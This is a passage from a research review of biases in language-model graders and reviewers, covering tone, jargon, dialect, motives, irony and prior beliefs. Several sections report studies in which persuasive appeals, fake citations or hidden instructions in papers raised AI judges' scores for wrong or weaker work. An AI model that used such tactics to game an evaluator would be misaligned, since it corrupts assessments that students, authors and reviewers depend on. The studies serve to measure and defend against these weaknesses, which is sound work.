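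The prompt can also change how much tone matters. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate answer more assertive shifted the judges' verdict probabilities by 0.04 to 0.11 under a baseline prompt and by at most 0.02 under the most resistant prompt tested. The shift was larger, 0.08 to 0.14, under a third prompt format.

*LLM-REVal* (2025), another study of AI peer review, found that model reviewers tend to give lower scores to papers that focus on limitations. This could reflect the same bias against caution, but those papers may also differ from the others in subject, ambition and results, which could explain their lower scores.

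### Jargon and formal notation

Li and colleagues' results on vocabulary leave open whether jargon has an effect, because both instructions for plainer writing told the rewriting model to keep necessary technical terms. The plain versions therefore still contained the field's specialist vocabulary, with shorter sentences and more ordinary words around it. The earlier essays on rent control replaced terms such as "excess demand" with everyday English, but the peer-review study did not test that kind of change.

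*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) separates specialist terms from other long words in an analysis of 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. The main measure was the share of words in an abstract with three or more syllables, excluding the field's terminology. Zheng then estimated how much reviewers' ratings rose with this share, controlling for the amount of jargon, variation in sentence length and the length of the abstract.

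In 2018, an abstract one standard deviation above average in complex words was associated with a human rating 0.142 standard deviations higher. By 2025 this advantage had disappeared (−0.015). Zheng compared this with reviews of papers from all eight years that a single family of models wrote between February and April 2025, using one prompt. In those reviews, the advantage was 0.080 for the 2018 papers and 0.082 for the 2025 papers.

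Because the machine reviewer is fixed, we can use it to separate a change in human reviewers from a change in papers. If the papers with complex abstracts had become worse, the machine's figure should have fallen too, provided that both kinds of reviewer respond similarly to such changes. Zheng argues that elaborate prose used to be evidence about the author because it took effort to write, and that human reviewers stopped giving it credit once a chatbot could produce it in seconds, while the fixed machine reviewer continued to.

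The machine reviewer's correlation of 0.08 comes from comparing different papers. Li and colleagues changed the words within the same paper and found almost no average effect, which suggests that much of Zheng's correlation has another cause. The two studies also used different models, and Zheng measured only the abstracts, although the machine reviewer read the full papers.

Yin and colleagues come closer to testing jargon itself, but they added it to incorrect answers together with fake citations and the names of institutions, and left the correct answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 then chose the correct answer only 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is close to chance. Ignorance of the facts is unlikely to explain Opus 4.6's mistakes, because it chose correctly 99.0% of the time when the wrong answers from the same collection were merely confident. The experiment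 cannot show how many of the mistakes the jargon caused, because a fake citation might have been persuasive in plain English too.

None of these experiments used student essays or policy analyses. A direct test would take a policy analysis, such as one of a carbon tax, and replace its technical terms with accurate everyday descriptions without changing its confidence, citations or reasoning. Economists would need to confirm that both versions made the same argument. Without such a test, the claim that judges give policy writing too much credit for jargon is an extrapolation from conference papers and short factual answers.

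The same gap exists for formal notation, such as an argument set out in symbols or numbered premises. In *What is good writing?*, the blogger jonasmoman describes pasting essays into several models, mostly Gemini and Claude Sonnet, and asking them for scores as in a writing contest. The blogger reports that a simple idea "competently formalized" scored far higher than a complex one explored well in ordinary prose, and that the models marked down plain analytical writing. This was an informal observation in which the blogger did not compare matched versions, and the formalised essays may have been clearer.

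The closest controlled test gives little support for a strong effect, though it concerns school-level mathematics. Yin and colleagues presented incorrect solutions with typeset equations, labelled steps and headings, and correct ones in plain text. Opus 4.6 chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B 91.2%. A judge that can check the arithmetic has little need to rely on presentation. The test does not show whether evaluators favour a philosophical argument written in symbols, because such an argument has no numerical answer to check.

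### Informal and non-native English

Making an already formal answer more formal raises its grade slightly at most, but informal English can lower the grade substantially compared with standard English. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They then made three altered versions of each answer, 180 in all: one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the answers from 1 to 10.

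The prompt told the judges not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English. The essays still lost marks for all three changes:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

Jadhav and colleagues report a very large effect size of 4.25 for Llama's penalty on informal essays. The effect size is the average penalty divided by the standard deviation of the penalties, so it is high partly because the penalty varied little between essays. Judging by the reported figures, most of the 20 informal essays lost exactly two points. The penalty itself is a better measure of how much a student's grade would suffer.

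Changes in wording lowered the scores of the mathematics and programming answers only slightly. The only clear effect was in mathematics, where Qwen scored answers with non-native phrasing 0.40 points lower. Both judges gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks regardless of wording, which could hide small preferences.

The rubric's criteria were correctness and completeness, and the prompt explicitly excluded style, so a penalty for informal language alone is a bias here. Many teachers would still defend the penalties because the affected task was writing, and an argumentative essay full of slang is usually a poor one.

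The penalty may not have been for informal language alone. One informal mathematics answer in the study includes the phrase "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" but keeps every step of the solution. An essay depends more on its exact wording. If "may reduce crime in some cities" becomes "cuts crime", the argument loses a qualification and deserves a lower mark. The researchers intended to preserve the content but report no independent check that they did. Larger losses of content in the essays could explain part of the difference between subjects.

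The penalties for grammar and spelling are the smallest, but they are the clearest evidence of bias because such errors normally leave the reasoning unchanged. Researchers could test the informal essays by translating the slang back into formal English and grading the result. If the marks did not recover, the first translation had probably damaged the argument.

The study also used only 20 essay questions, the researchers wrote the answers themselves, and both models date from 2024. The results show that an instruction to ignore style can fail, but they don't show how much a current judge would penalize real students.

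Walsh and Ivan obtained a very different result with newer models and a system designed to ignore style. The system uses GPT-5-series models to identify relevant behaviour in a short answer, and a regression trained on human ratings then converts what they identify into a score from 1 to 5. Answers rewritten at a US seventh- to eighth-grade reading level averaged 3.10, and those rewritten at a college reading level averaged 3.22.

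Spelling hardly mattered either. Randomly changing 30% of the characters made the text barely legible but lowered the average score only from 3.11 to 2.98. Adding a stock sentence about acting in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" had a slightly larger effect, raising the average to 3.28. This is some evidence that evaluators reward answers for saying what is expected, although the sentence does add a little relevant content.

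Better models, shorter answers and the separation of finding evidence from awarding marks could help explain why the results differ from those of Jadhav and colleagues. The studies also changed the wording of answers in different ways, and a judge could accept the short words of simple standard English while penalising slang such as "gotta". Walsh and Ivan work for the company that provides the test, so an independent replication would be valuable.

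### First language and dialect

Real essays by non-native writers show a related pattern, though the evidence is not from matched versions. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained a version of Gemma 3 27B on 480 marked essays. The model then scored 12,100 essays by speakers of 11 first languages, taken from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Within each of the test's three proficiency bands, essays by speakers of European languages scored higher than those by speakers of East Asian languages.

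Comparing essays within a band removes the largest differences in proficiency, but with only three bands, writers in the same band can still differ in proficiency. If the European-language writers in the middle band were mostly near its top and the East Asian-language writers near its bottom, an unbiased judge would show the same gap. TOEFL measures English proficiency, so the model should respond to language. The finding does not by itself establish that the model was unfair, but it is a reason to compare the model with human markers on a finer scale.

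Dialect studies control more closely for meaning, but they ask models to judge people instead of essays. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji with ten open-weight models. Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and associated the varieties with different stereotypes.

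The format of the judgement may also matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models were biased against tweets in African American English when rating them alone, and more biased when comparing them directly with tweets in Standard American English. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias further. If models show the same pattern when grading essays, a school that switched from direct scoring to pairwise comparison to get better rankings could further disadvantage students who write in a non-standard dialect.

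## Do evaluators treat stated and hidden motives differently?

Suppose a student whose family owns several rented flats writes an essay against rent control. She can declare that interest or leave it out. Her essay may also discuss other people's motives. To explain why a city council repealed its rent controls, she could accept the councillors' stated reason, that repeal would encourage builders to put up more flats, or argue that they were really repaying the developers who funded their campaigns.

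A judge that marks a writer down for having a personal interest might still reward her for suspecting that others, such as councillors, have one, so the two reactions need separate tests. There is some evidence on how judges treat writers' own motives, though little of it comes from essays. There is almost none on how they treat the motives that writers attribute to others.

### Open appeals for a better mark

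Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested appeals meant to win a higher mark, using mathematics answers rather than essays. GPT-4o wrote wrong solutions, with mistakes in arithmetic, logic or notation, to problems from six benchmarks. The researchers then added seven kinds of appeal to the solutions. Fourteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the appeals.

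The main results cover four judges: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each of the 24 cases below is one judge's average score on one benchmark.

| Appeal | Content of the added sentence | Cases in which scores rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The writer took care and trusts that the mark will reflect it | 23 | 2.3% |
| Consistency | The judge has approved similar solutions before | 22 | 3.6% |
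| Identity | A model built for logic would naturally agree | 20 | 2.3% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.5% |
| Flattery | The judge has the expertise to see the reasoning | 16 | 1.2% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.4% |
| Pity | The solution has faults but took great effort | 7 | 0.9% |

The largest rise among these judges was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on competition problems went from 3.88 to 4.19 after a consistency appeal. Among the other ten judges, the very small Llama 3.2 1B raised one average by 53%. The averages from GPT-4.1 mini, the newest judge, never changed by more than 4%.

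The last column overstates the danger because it omits every case where scores fell. Averaged over all six benchmarks, GPT-4o's scores rose by less than 2% after appeals to consistency or reciprocity. They fell by 1.8% after pleas for sympathy and by 4.5% after claims of majority support.

Appeals to reciprocity nearly always raised these judges' scores, while appeals to pity usually lowered them. Both openly show that the writer wants a better mark, so that wish is unlikely to explain the changes. In reciprocity appeals, the writer also calls the solution clear and well organised, while in pleas for sympathy the writer admits that it has faults. The judges may have scored as if both descriptions were accurate. Since every solution was wrong, a judge that checked the solution more carefully after reading an admission of faults would have been right to give a lower score.

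The experiment can't settle this, because it compared each appeal with no added sentence, not with a neutral sentence of similar length. It also had no version in which the writer secretly tried to get a better mark.

Instructing Qwen 2.5 14B, as the judge, to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened the effect of appeals to consistency but did little against appeals to reciprocity or identity. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make persuasion more effective, because the persuasive wording often appeared in its justification.

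*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that adding an ordinary plausible explanation to an answer about an image shifted judges about as much, on average, as adding deliberate persuasion. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that hidden instructions in graded papers had negligible effects on most leading models but raised an older, smaller model's scores by nearly 20 percentage points.

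### Disclosed interests

A financial interest, unlike a wish for a good mark, can be a reason to doubt what the writer claims. If the student discloses that her family rents out flats, her teacher might sensibly check her figures or look for evidence she has left out. But if the figures are correct and the evidence is complete, the essay deserves the same mark as an identical one by someone with no flats. The interest matters more if her argument depends on an account of her parents' tenants that nobody can check.

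Language models can make this sort of allowance in simple cases. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a mathematical account of how a rational listener treats advice. The speaker is assumed to care about

$$R = \lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S,$$

where R_L is the listener's gain from following the advice, R_S is the speaker's gain, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (altruistic). An adviser with λ near 0 and a large commission would recommend a fund whether or not it was any good, so the recommendation tells the listener very little.

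Wu and colleagues wrote short scenarios in finance, property and medicine, in which 16 combinations of speaker and incentive led to the same recommendation. Each model rated how far it trusted the speaker, how attractive the incentive was, and how good the recommended option was. The researchers then calculated how a rational listener with the same trust and incentive ratings would have judged the option. The correlation between this calculated judgment and the model's own was .91 for GPT-4o and .85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was lower for models trained to reason at length, at .71 for o1 and .33 for DeepSeek-R1.

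The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B all fell below .2 on 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to at most .31. Even with that sentence, the models fitted the rational account better on the shortest quarter of the messages than on the longest.

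An essay is longer than most advertisements, so a judge might easily lose track of an interest declared in the opening paragraph. But the low correlations don't show that the models were gullible. A model that distrusted every sponsor equally would also have a correlation near zero, because its opinions would not vary with its own ratings of trust and incentive. These models are also old now, and they judged products rather than writing.

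Human reviewers also seem to respond less to declared interests in real work than in simplified tests. In most earlier experiments, clinicians read short fictional abstracts and found the research less credible when it came with a declared conflict of interest. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial on manuscripts sent to a medical journal. Reviewers who saw the authors' declarations gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who did not. Papers with a declared conflict averaged 2.96 when reviewers saw the declaration and 2.85 when they did not. Their scores were therefore slightly higher with disclosure, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The reviewers had nevertheless believed they could correct for conflicts they knew about.

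Some current AI reviewers penalise papers for disclosing the use of AI, which is a different kind of disclosure from a financial interest. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section in which authors state how they used AI. Five Claude and Gemini models and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, rated the papers from 0 to 10 in October and November 2026.

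Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change the ratings from any reviewer that saw the disclosure. Some reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI tools had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step. Gemini 4 Argon lowered its ratings by 0.48 points when asked only for a rating and by 0.32 when it wrote a review first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its ratings by 0.19 and 0.13 points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant penalty.

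Even a small penalty can get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on a single AI reviewer's ratings. If one accepted paper then disclosed that an AI agent had run its experiments, Sonnet was 18 percentage points more likely to reject it than when reviewing the unchanged paper a second time. For Argon, the increase was 16 points. Both figures come from the setting without a written review.

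Leysen and colleagues call the penalty a bias because the reviewers lowered their ratings without checking the code or data. One could reply that the reviewers had none to check, and that experiments run by an AI agent might be less reliable. This defence would not apply to a judge who marked down the rent-control essay, because the essay contained all its evidence.

The study does not show whether authors would do better to say nothing about AI use, because its baseline was an explicit statement that they had used none. That statement might itself make a good impression.

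*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked models to look for conflicts of interest in cancer research. In many instances, they supported their answer by citing the paper's own declaration that it had none, which suggests that conflicts may be easy to conceal. GPT-5 Nano also described ordinary university funding as a potential concern. A model that did both would miss conflicts that authors falsely denied and flag harmless funding that they disclosed.

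### Hidden motives attributed to others

There seems to be no published controlled test of whether model judges give higher grades to cynical, conspiratorial or official explanations of the same events. A bias in either direction is plausible.

A judge might mistake suspicion for depth, because the essay that looks for motives behind the councillors' words appears to do more analysis than the one that repeats them, even if it offers no evidence about the developers. People similarly associate cynicism with ability. In one experiment from *The cynical genius illusion* (Stavrova and Ehlebracht, 2019), participants chose between a cynic and an idealist for a series of tasks and tests of mental ability, such as solving a mathematics problem or proofreading an essay. On average, they chose the cynic 70% of the time. The figure was 56% when the researchers described the other person's views as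 "positive" instead of "idealistic" and dropped the social tasks.

The belief that cynics are smarter is mostly wrong. In data on about 200,000 people from 30 countries, Stavrova and Ehlebracht found that cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic skill. But the participants who held this belief had some reason for it, because the description of the cynic included scrutinising the motives behind apparently selfless acts, which sounds like a mental skill. Models could have picked up the same association from human writing and ratings, but this is conjecture, since the participants were judging people and no model took part.

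Two studies of models make it somewhat more plausible. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) gave models survey questions about conspiracies and found moderate agreement with general ideas, such as that the truth is hidden from the public. *ConspirED* (2025) reports that models can identify signs of conspiratorial thinking, such as reinterpreting contrary evidence as support, but that such content misleads them more easily than other misinformation does. Neither study tested grading, and a model could agree that officials hide things but still give a low mark to an essay that doesn't show what they hid.

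A judge could also err by treating every unproved motive as poorly supported. The councillors' public reason can be quoted and dated, but a hidden motive usually has to be inferred. If the rubric asks for support for each claim, the essay that alleges a hidden motive will tend to lose marks. That is fair when the essay offers only insinuation. But a judge that accepted nothing short of a confession would also mark down a historian who reasoned carefully from who met whom, who paid whom and which alternatives the council turned down.

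Whether the preference is fair therefore depends on the evidence in the essay. Suppose the council rejected a cheaper plan that would have produced more flats but less profit for its donors. That fact fits the hidden motive better than the public one, and an essay that uses it well deserves credit. If the evidence fits both explanations equally well, a judge that regularly gives one a higher mark is relying on something other than the evidence, perhaps a general assumption about politicians.

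### A test with matched essays

Matched essays could answer both questions. To test the effect of the writer's own motive, each essay would need three versions that differ in one sentence: the writer declares a financial interest in the outcome, says she has none, or makes a neutral statement of the same length. Comparing all three would separate a penalty for admitting an interest from a reward for denying one. The judge should also rate the credibility of the claims separately from the quality of the essay, since a declared interest could reasonably lower the first rating without lowering the second.

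The neutral version serves as the concealed one, because an interest that leaves no trace in the text gives a judge nothing to respond to. Real concealment often leaves traces, however. A detection prompt in *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) lists several commercial ones, including advertisements presented as friendly advice and the recommendation of a single product without alternatives. Adding such traces changes the content, so researchers should put them in both essays of a pair and vary only the disclosure. They should also have half the essays argue for rent control and half against, in case the judge is biased towards one side.

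Motives attributed to others are harder to test, because "the councillors wanted more flats" and "the councillors were repaying their donors" are different claims. Researchers can keep the facts the same across two essays, but the explanations will still differ. One solution is to write a set of cases in which the facts favour the public reason in half and the hidden motive, equally strongly, in the other half. Each case would have two essays, one for each explanation, of equal quality in every other respect. An unbiased evaluator would prefer the better-supported essay in both halves, so the two explanations would receive equal marks on average. An evaluator biased toward suspicion would give the hidden-motive essays higher marks overall. Human experts would have to confirm that the evidence was equally strong in the two halves.

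The number of pairs depends on how much the score differences vary. Let s be the standard deviation of the paired differences and d the average shift that the study should be able to detect. With n independent pairs, the standard error of the average difference is s/√n. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true shift must be a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

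$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{d}\right)^2.$$

If s is 0.8 points, the researchers need (2.8 × 0.8/0.2)² = 125.4, or 126 pairs, to detect a shift of 0.2. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take four times as many, about 502. For the test of attributed motives, 126 cases would mean 63 of each kind. The researchers would calculate s separately for each half so that the intended difference in evidence does not inflate it.

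The value of 0.8 is an assumption, and an estimate from a small pilot study should replace it. Grading each essay several times would reduce only the part of s that comes from chance differences between calls. Testing several judges also raises the number of pairs needed, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. With six judges and a simple correction that divides the 5% false-positive rate among them, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.64 and the number of pairs needed rises to 194.

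The pairs must also be independent. A set of 126 essays about only six policies would contain less information than the formula assumes, because a judge's unusual bias about landlords, for example, could affect its grade on every essay about rent control. The study would need 630 gradings (three versions of each of 126 essays, plus two essays for each of 126 cases). At the average of 5.8 cents per review that Leysen and colleagues report, these would cost about $37 per judge. Most of the work would be writing the essays and having experts check that each pair matched.

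## Can evaluators recognise irony in an essay?

Rhetorical irony is saying one thing so that the reader understands another. In Jonathan Swift's "A Modest Proposal" (1729), an earnest narrator suggests that poor Irish families sell their one-year-old children as food for the rich, and works out how many children the country could supply each year and what they would cost. Swift wanted readers to see how landlords and politicians already treated the Irish poor. The narrator says the dish will suit landlords, who "have already devoured most of the parents", and he dismisses several reforms that Swift supported, such as taxing absentee landlords.

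Sarcasm is a cutting remark at someone's expense, often a simple irony, as when a teacher praises a student's punctuality after he arrives an hour late. Satire ridicules a person, institution or custom, sometimes through irony, as in Swift's "A Modest Proposal", and sometimes through open insult or exaggeration instead. A writer who makes an error, by contrast, means what the words say. A student who sincerely used Swift's exact words to argue for selling children would be making a terrible argument.

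The words alone may not show whether a statement is sincere or ironic. In two scenes from *(RSA)^2* (2025), Simon tells Lara that her dress must be custom made. He is sincere when the dress fits and ironic when it is far too long. As *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023) explains, understanding irony depends on knowing something about its subject. Any model has the knowledge needed to understand Swift's irony, but a student's mock defence of her school's new timetable might depend on local facts that the model lacks.

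Searches found no study in which model judges graded both an ironic and a plain version of the same argument. The available evidence comes from short statements, satirical news and jokes, so it can show how grading might go wrong but not how often it does.

### Taking the proposal literally

A judge that read Swift's essay literally might fail it as immoral or harmful, especially if the judge also marks down conclusions it rejects. But a literal reading could also lead to a high mark. Swift's narrator lists the advantages of his proposal by number, and his argument has the elaborated reasons, specific details and strong organisation required for the top score on the ASAP letters. A high mark therefore doesn't show that the judge recognised the irony.

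*Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (Zhou, 2026) came closest to a matched test, though it tested content moderation rather than essay grading. Zhou compared formal and ironic versions of 300 short Chinese statements. The ironic versions mocked a view by pretending to endorse it, as Swift did. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, judged whether each statement was toxic, discriminatory or possible misinformation. They mislabelled 10.9% of the formal versions and 23.5% of the ironic ones. Kimi K3 mislabelled about 2.7% of both, while the other four models mislabelled 20% to 42% of the ironic versions.

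Most of the errors made a statement look milder than it was. A literal reading of Swift would have the opposite effect, because his words are more shocking than his meaning.

People also found the ironic statements difficult. Three outside annotators agreed almost perfectly on the formal statements (a kappa of .91) but poorly on the ironic ones (.30). On a sample of 34 ironic statements, the models' error rate was 28% when judged against the research team's labels and 52% against the annotators' majority vote. The true error rate is therefore very uncertain, although irony increased errors by a similar amount under both sets of labels.

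Models may treat an ironic tone itself as a sign of harm. Zhou gave four models 80 neutral statements written in an ironic style, and the models flagged about 60% as harmful even when they could choose a "benign" label. Zhou does not give a rate for the same statements in plain language, so it is unclear how much of the 60% was due to the irony.

Telling the models to judge the writer's real intent reduced their error rate on ironic statements from 28.8% to 19.2%. A general instruction to be careful reduced it by only two points. Having a model rewrite the statements in formal language first raised it by 21.9 points. If a school had a model summarise essays before grading them, the summaries might lose the irony in the same way.

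Irony could be easier to recognise in essays than in these short statements because essays give the reader more clues. Someone who missed the irony on the first page of Swift's *A Modest Proposal* might catch it at the remark about landlords.

### Explaining satirical news

In 2013 NCTE, the American association of English teachers, objected to machine scoring partly because computers could not recognise or judge humour or irony. Current models can explain satire well, at least when they are told it is satire. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, asked four small open-weight models to explain 500 articles from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site, and 500 from its American counterpart, The Onion. Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, explained 100 of the Australian articles.

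Gemini 3 Flash scored the explanations, giving up to 5 points for identifying the target of the satire (the real person, event or phenomenon behind the joke) and up to 5 for explaining how the satire worked. On the Australian articles, the GPT-5.6 models averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 for identifying the target, while the small models averaged about 2 or less. The small models often retold the fiction as fact. Given an Onion article about a man's disappointment at finishing a carton of ice cream, one described the man as though he were real. According to the judge, the joke was the use of sports language to describe overeating.

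The prompts told every model that the articles were satire, so the study did not test whether the models could recognise satire unaided. An evaluator grading essays would not be told which ones were satirical.

To check the judge, the three researchers themselves scored 50 of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations of Australian articles. Only about half of these explanations came from a prompt that asked for the last four parts in the table, so each of those rows is based on 23 or 24 explanations.

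| Part of the explanation | Human average | Judge average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real target of the satire | 2.70 | 1.98 | .68 |
| Overall explanation | 3.24 | 3.00 | .68 |
| Type of narrator (0 or 1) | 0.70 | 0.44 | .76 |
| What the narrator says on the surface | 4.01 | 3.64 | .30 |
| What the writer really believes | 3.49 | 3.36 | .62 |
| How the gap creates the satire | 3.40 | 2.84 | .44 |

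The judge was stricter than the researchers on all six parts, and its scores correlated significantly with theirs on every part except the surface account. The researchers did not agree with one another on the surface account either, so little can be concluded about the judge from that exception. The other correlations may be somewhat inflated, because Gupta and colleagues chose explanations from across the judge's whole range of scores, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation.

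Even a perfect result here would mean only that a judge can grade explanations of irony. A judge that can pick out the best commentary on "A Modest Proposal" might still give the essay itself a low mark.

### Seeing irony or depth that is not there

A test of whether evaluators recognise irony must include texts without it, because a judge that called every essay ironic would still label Swift's satire correctly. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026) tested two older models on English tweets that people had labelled as ironic or not. Asking one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to reason step by step improved its irony detection by up to 46%, so the prompt can greatly affect performance.

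A prompt can also lead a judge to find irony where there is none. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) cites earlier work in which model judges tended to accept the premise of a question, particularly when interpreting humour. A teacher who asks a judge how well an essay uses irony implies that the essay uses it.

Models can also find connections that people do not see. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, studied oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a set topic. They collected answers to 200 topics from two websites where users vote for the funniest. To create irrelevant answers, they took the winning answer to one topic and attached it to another. Native speakers of Japanese and three models then rated each answer's funniness from 0 to 4:

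| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Taken from another topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Deliberately serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

People rated the irrelevant answers as the least funny, but Gemini rated them almost as highly as the winners. The models gave low scores to serious answers, so they did not rate everything as funny.

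One possible explanation is that a winning joke stays funny even under the wrong topic. But the models also rated the irrelevant answers between 2.5 and 3.2 for relevance, compared with 0.9 from people, so they seem to have inferred a connection that wasn't there. Sakabe and colleagues also found that people's funniness ratings were most closely related to how relatable an answer was, and the models' to how novel it was. A model that favours novelty in this way might mistake an abrupt change of subject in an essay for clever irony. However, half of the topics were images, and all three models date from 2025.

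Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Drivel-ology*, tested whether models can tell texts with a hidden meaning from texts without one. They collected texts in six languages. Of these, 600 were remarks that sound like nonsense but make a point. In one, the speaker admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalism so much that he bought all the merchandise. Another 600 were ordinary sentences or pure nonsense.

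Seven models sorted the texts into those with a hidden point and those without. Accuracy ranged from 58% for Llama 3 8B to 82% for DeepSeek V3, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures do not separate hidden points that the models missed from ones they invented.

The models did better when they had to choose the right interpretation of a remark from five options, with accuracies of 77% to 87%. In a harder version with "none of the above" as a sixth option, six of the seven scored between 2% and 16%. Random guessing would have scored higher, so they must have been drawn to a wrong option. With English prompts, accuracy on the harder version rose with model size, from 6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to about 46% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues could not afford to test the strongest models of the time, so the results are a poor guide to current judges.

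In the satire study, one judge credited an explanation with insight it lacked. The Betoota Advocate had joked that Canada, a major power in winter sports, was a struggling "minnow nation" at the Winter Olympics. The explanation took this claim as true and based a neat account of the gap between narrator and author on it. Gemini 3 Flash gave it 1 out of 5 for the target of the satire but 4 out of 5 for the explanation. The language of literary analysis may have raised the second score, much as polished wording can win marks for meaningless prose.

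### Understanding the irony and still deducting marks

An evaluator can fully understand Swift's irony and still deduct marks because he never states his thesis. If the rubric requires an explicit thesis, the deduction is correct and a human marker should make it too. But if the rubric asks only for a clear position, the deduction is a bias, because irony can make a position clear without stating it.

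Grading the use of evidence raises a similar problem. The narrator's calculations support selling children and don't directly support the reforms Swift wanted. A judge working through the criteria one at a time might call them irrelevant, although their cold precision makes the essay's point. The researchers who compared six models with the ASAP raters suspected that models apply rubrics more literally than people do, which makes this mistake plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

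For this reason, success at recognising irony does not establish fair grading. Suppose a judge recognises the irony in a share p of ironic essays. Let a be the average score shift between the ironic and plain versions when it recognises the irony, and b the average shift when it does not. The overall shift is

$$pa + (1-p)b.$$

If the judge recognises 90% of the ironic essays but takes half a point off each for lacking a thesis, and takes three points off each one it misreads, the average score changes by 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−3), or −0.75 points. Most of that loss, 0.45 points, comes from essays the judge recognised as ironic. If it recognised all of them, it would still take half a point off each.

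A test could ask the judge for the writer's position in one call and for a grade in another. Separate calls would keep the question about the writer's position from hinting at the irony before the judge grades the essay. The essays would have to be new, because models' training data includes "A Modest Proposal" and a great deal of commentary on it. Each ironic essay would need a plain version that readers interpret as taking the same position, and a sincere defence of the literal proposal to catch judges that treat anything outrageous as ironic.

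Human markers should also grade all three versions. In a writing class, good irony may deserve a higher mark than a plain statement of the same view, so a fair judge's score shift may not be zero. It should match the shift of human markers who understood the irony.

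## Do an essay's conclusion and its author's identity change the grade?

Sincere essays, like satire, can lose marks because the judge disagrees with their conclusions. If one student argues for rent control and another argues against it equally well, a marker with firm views on the subject may prefer the essay they agree with. Knowing who wrote an essay can also sway a marker, which is why many examiners hide candidates' names.

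### Conclusions the judge already believes

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can rate persuasive writing without regard to their own beliefs. They assembled 27,756 arguments on opposing sides of 1,263 claims, of which 473 were matters of opinion, 442 were misinformation and 348 were harmful. Models rated each argument's persuasiveness from 1 to 7, and all 15 models in the study were biased towards what they already believed.

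The simplest test used single sentences with no argument. One judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1. Changing "can" to "cannot" raised the score to 6, and the judge praised the sentence for its "reliance on evidence", though it contains none. Human raters gave both versions a 1. Some bare assertions that matched a judge's beliefs scored 6 or 7, while well-made arguments for the other side scored 1 or 2.

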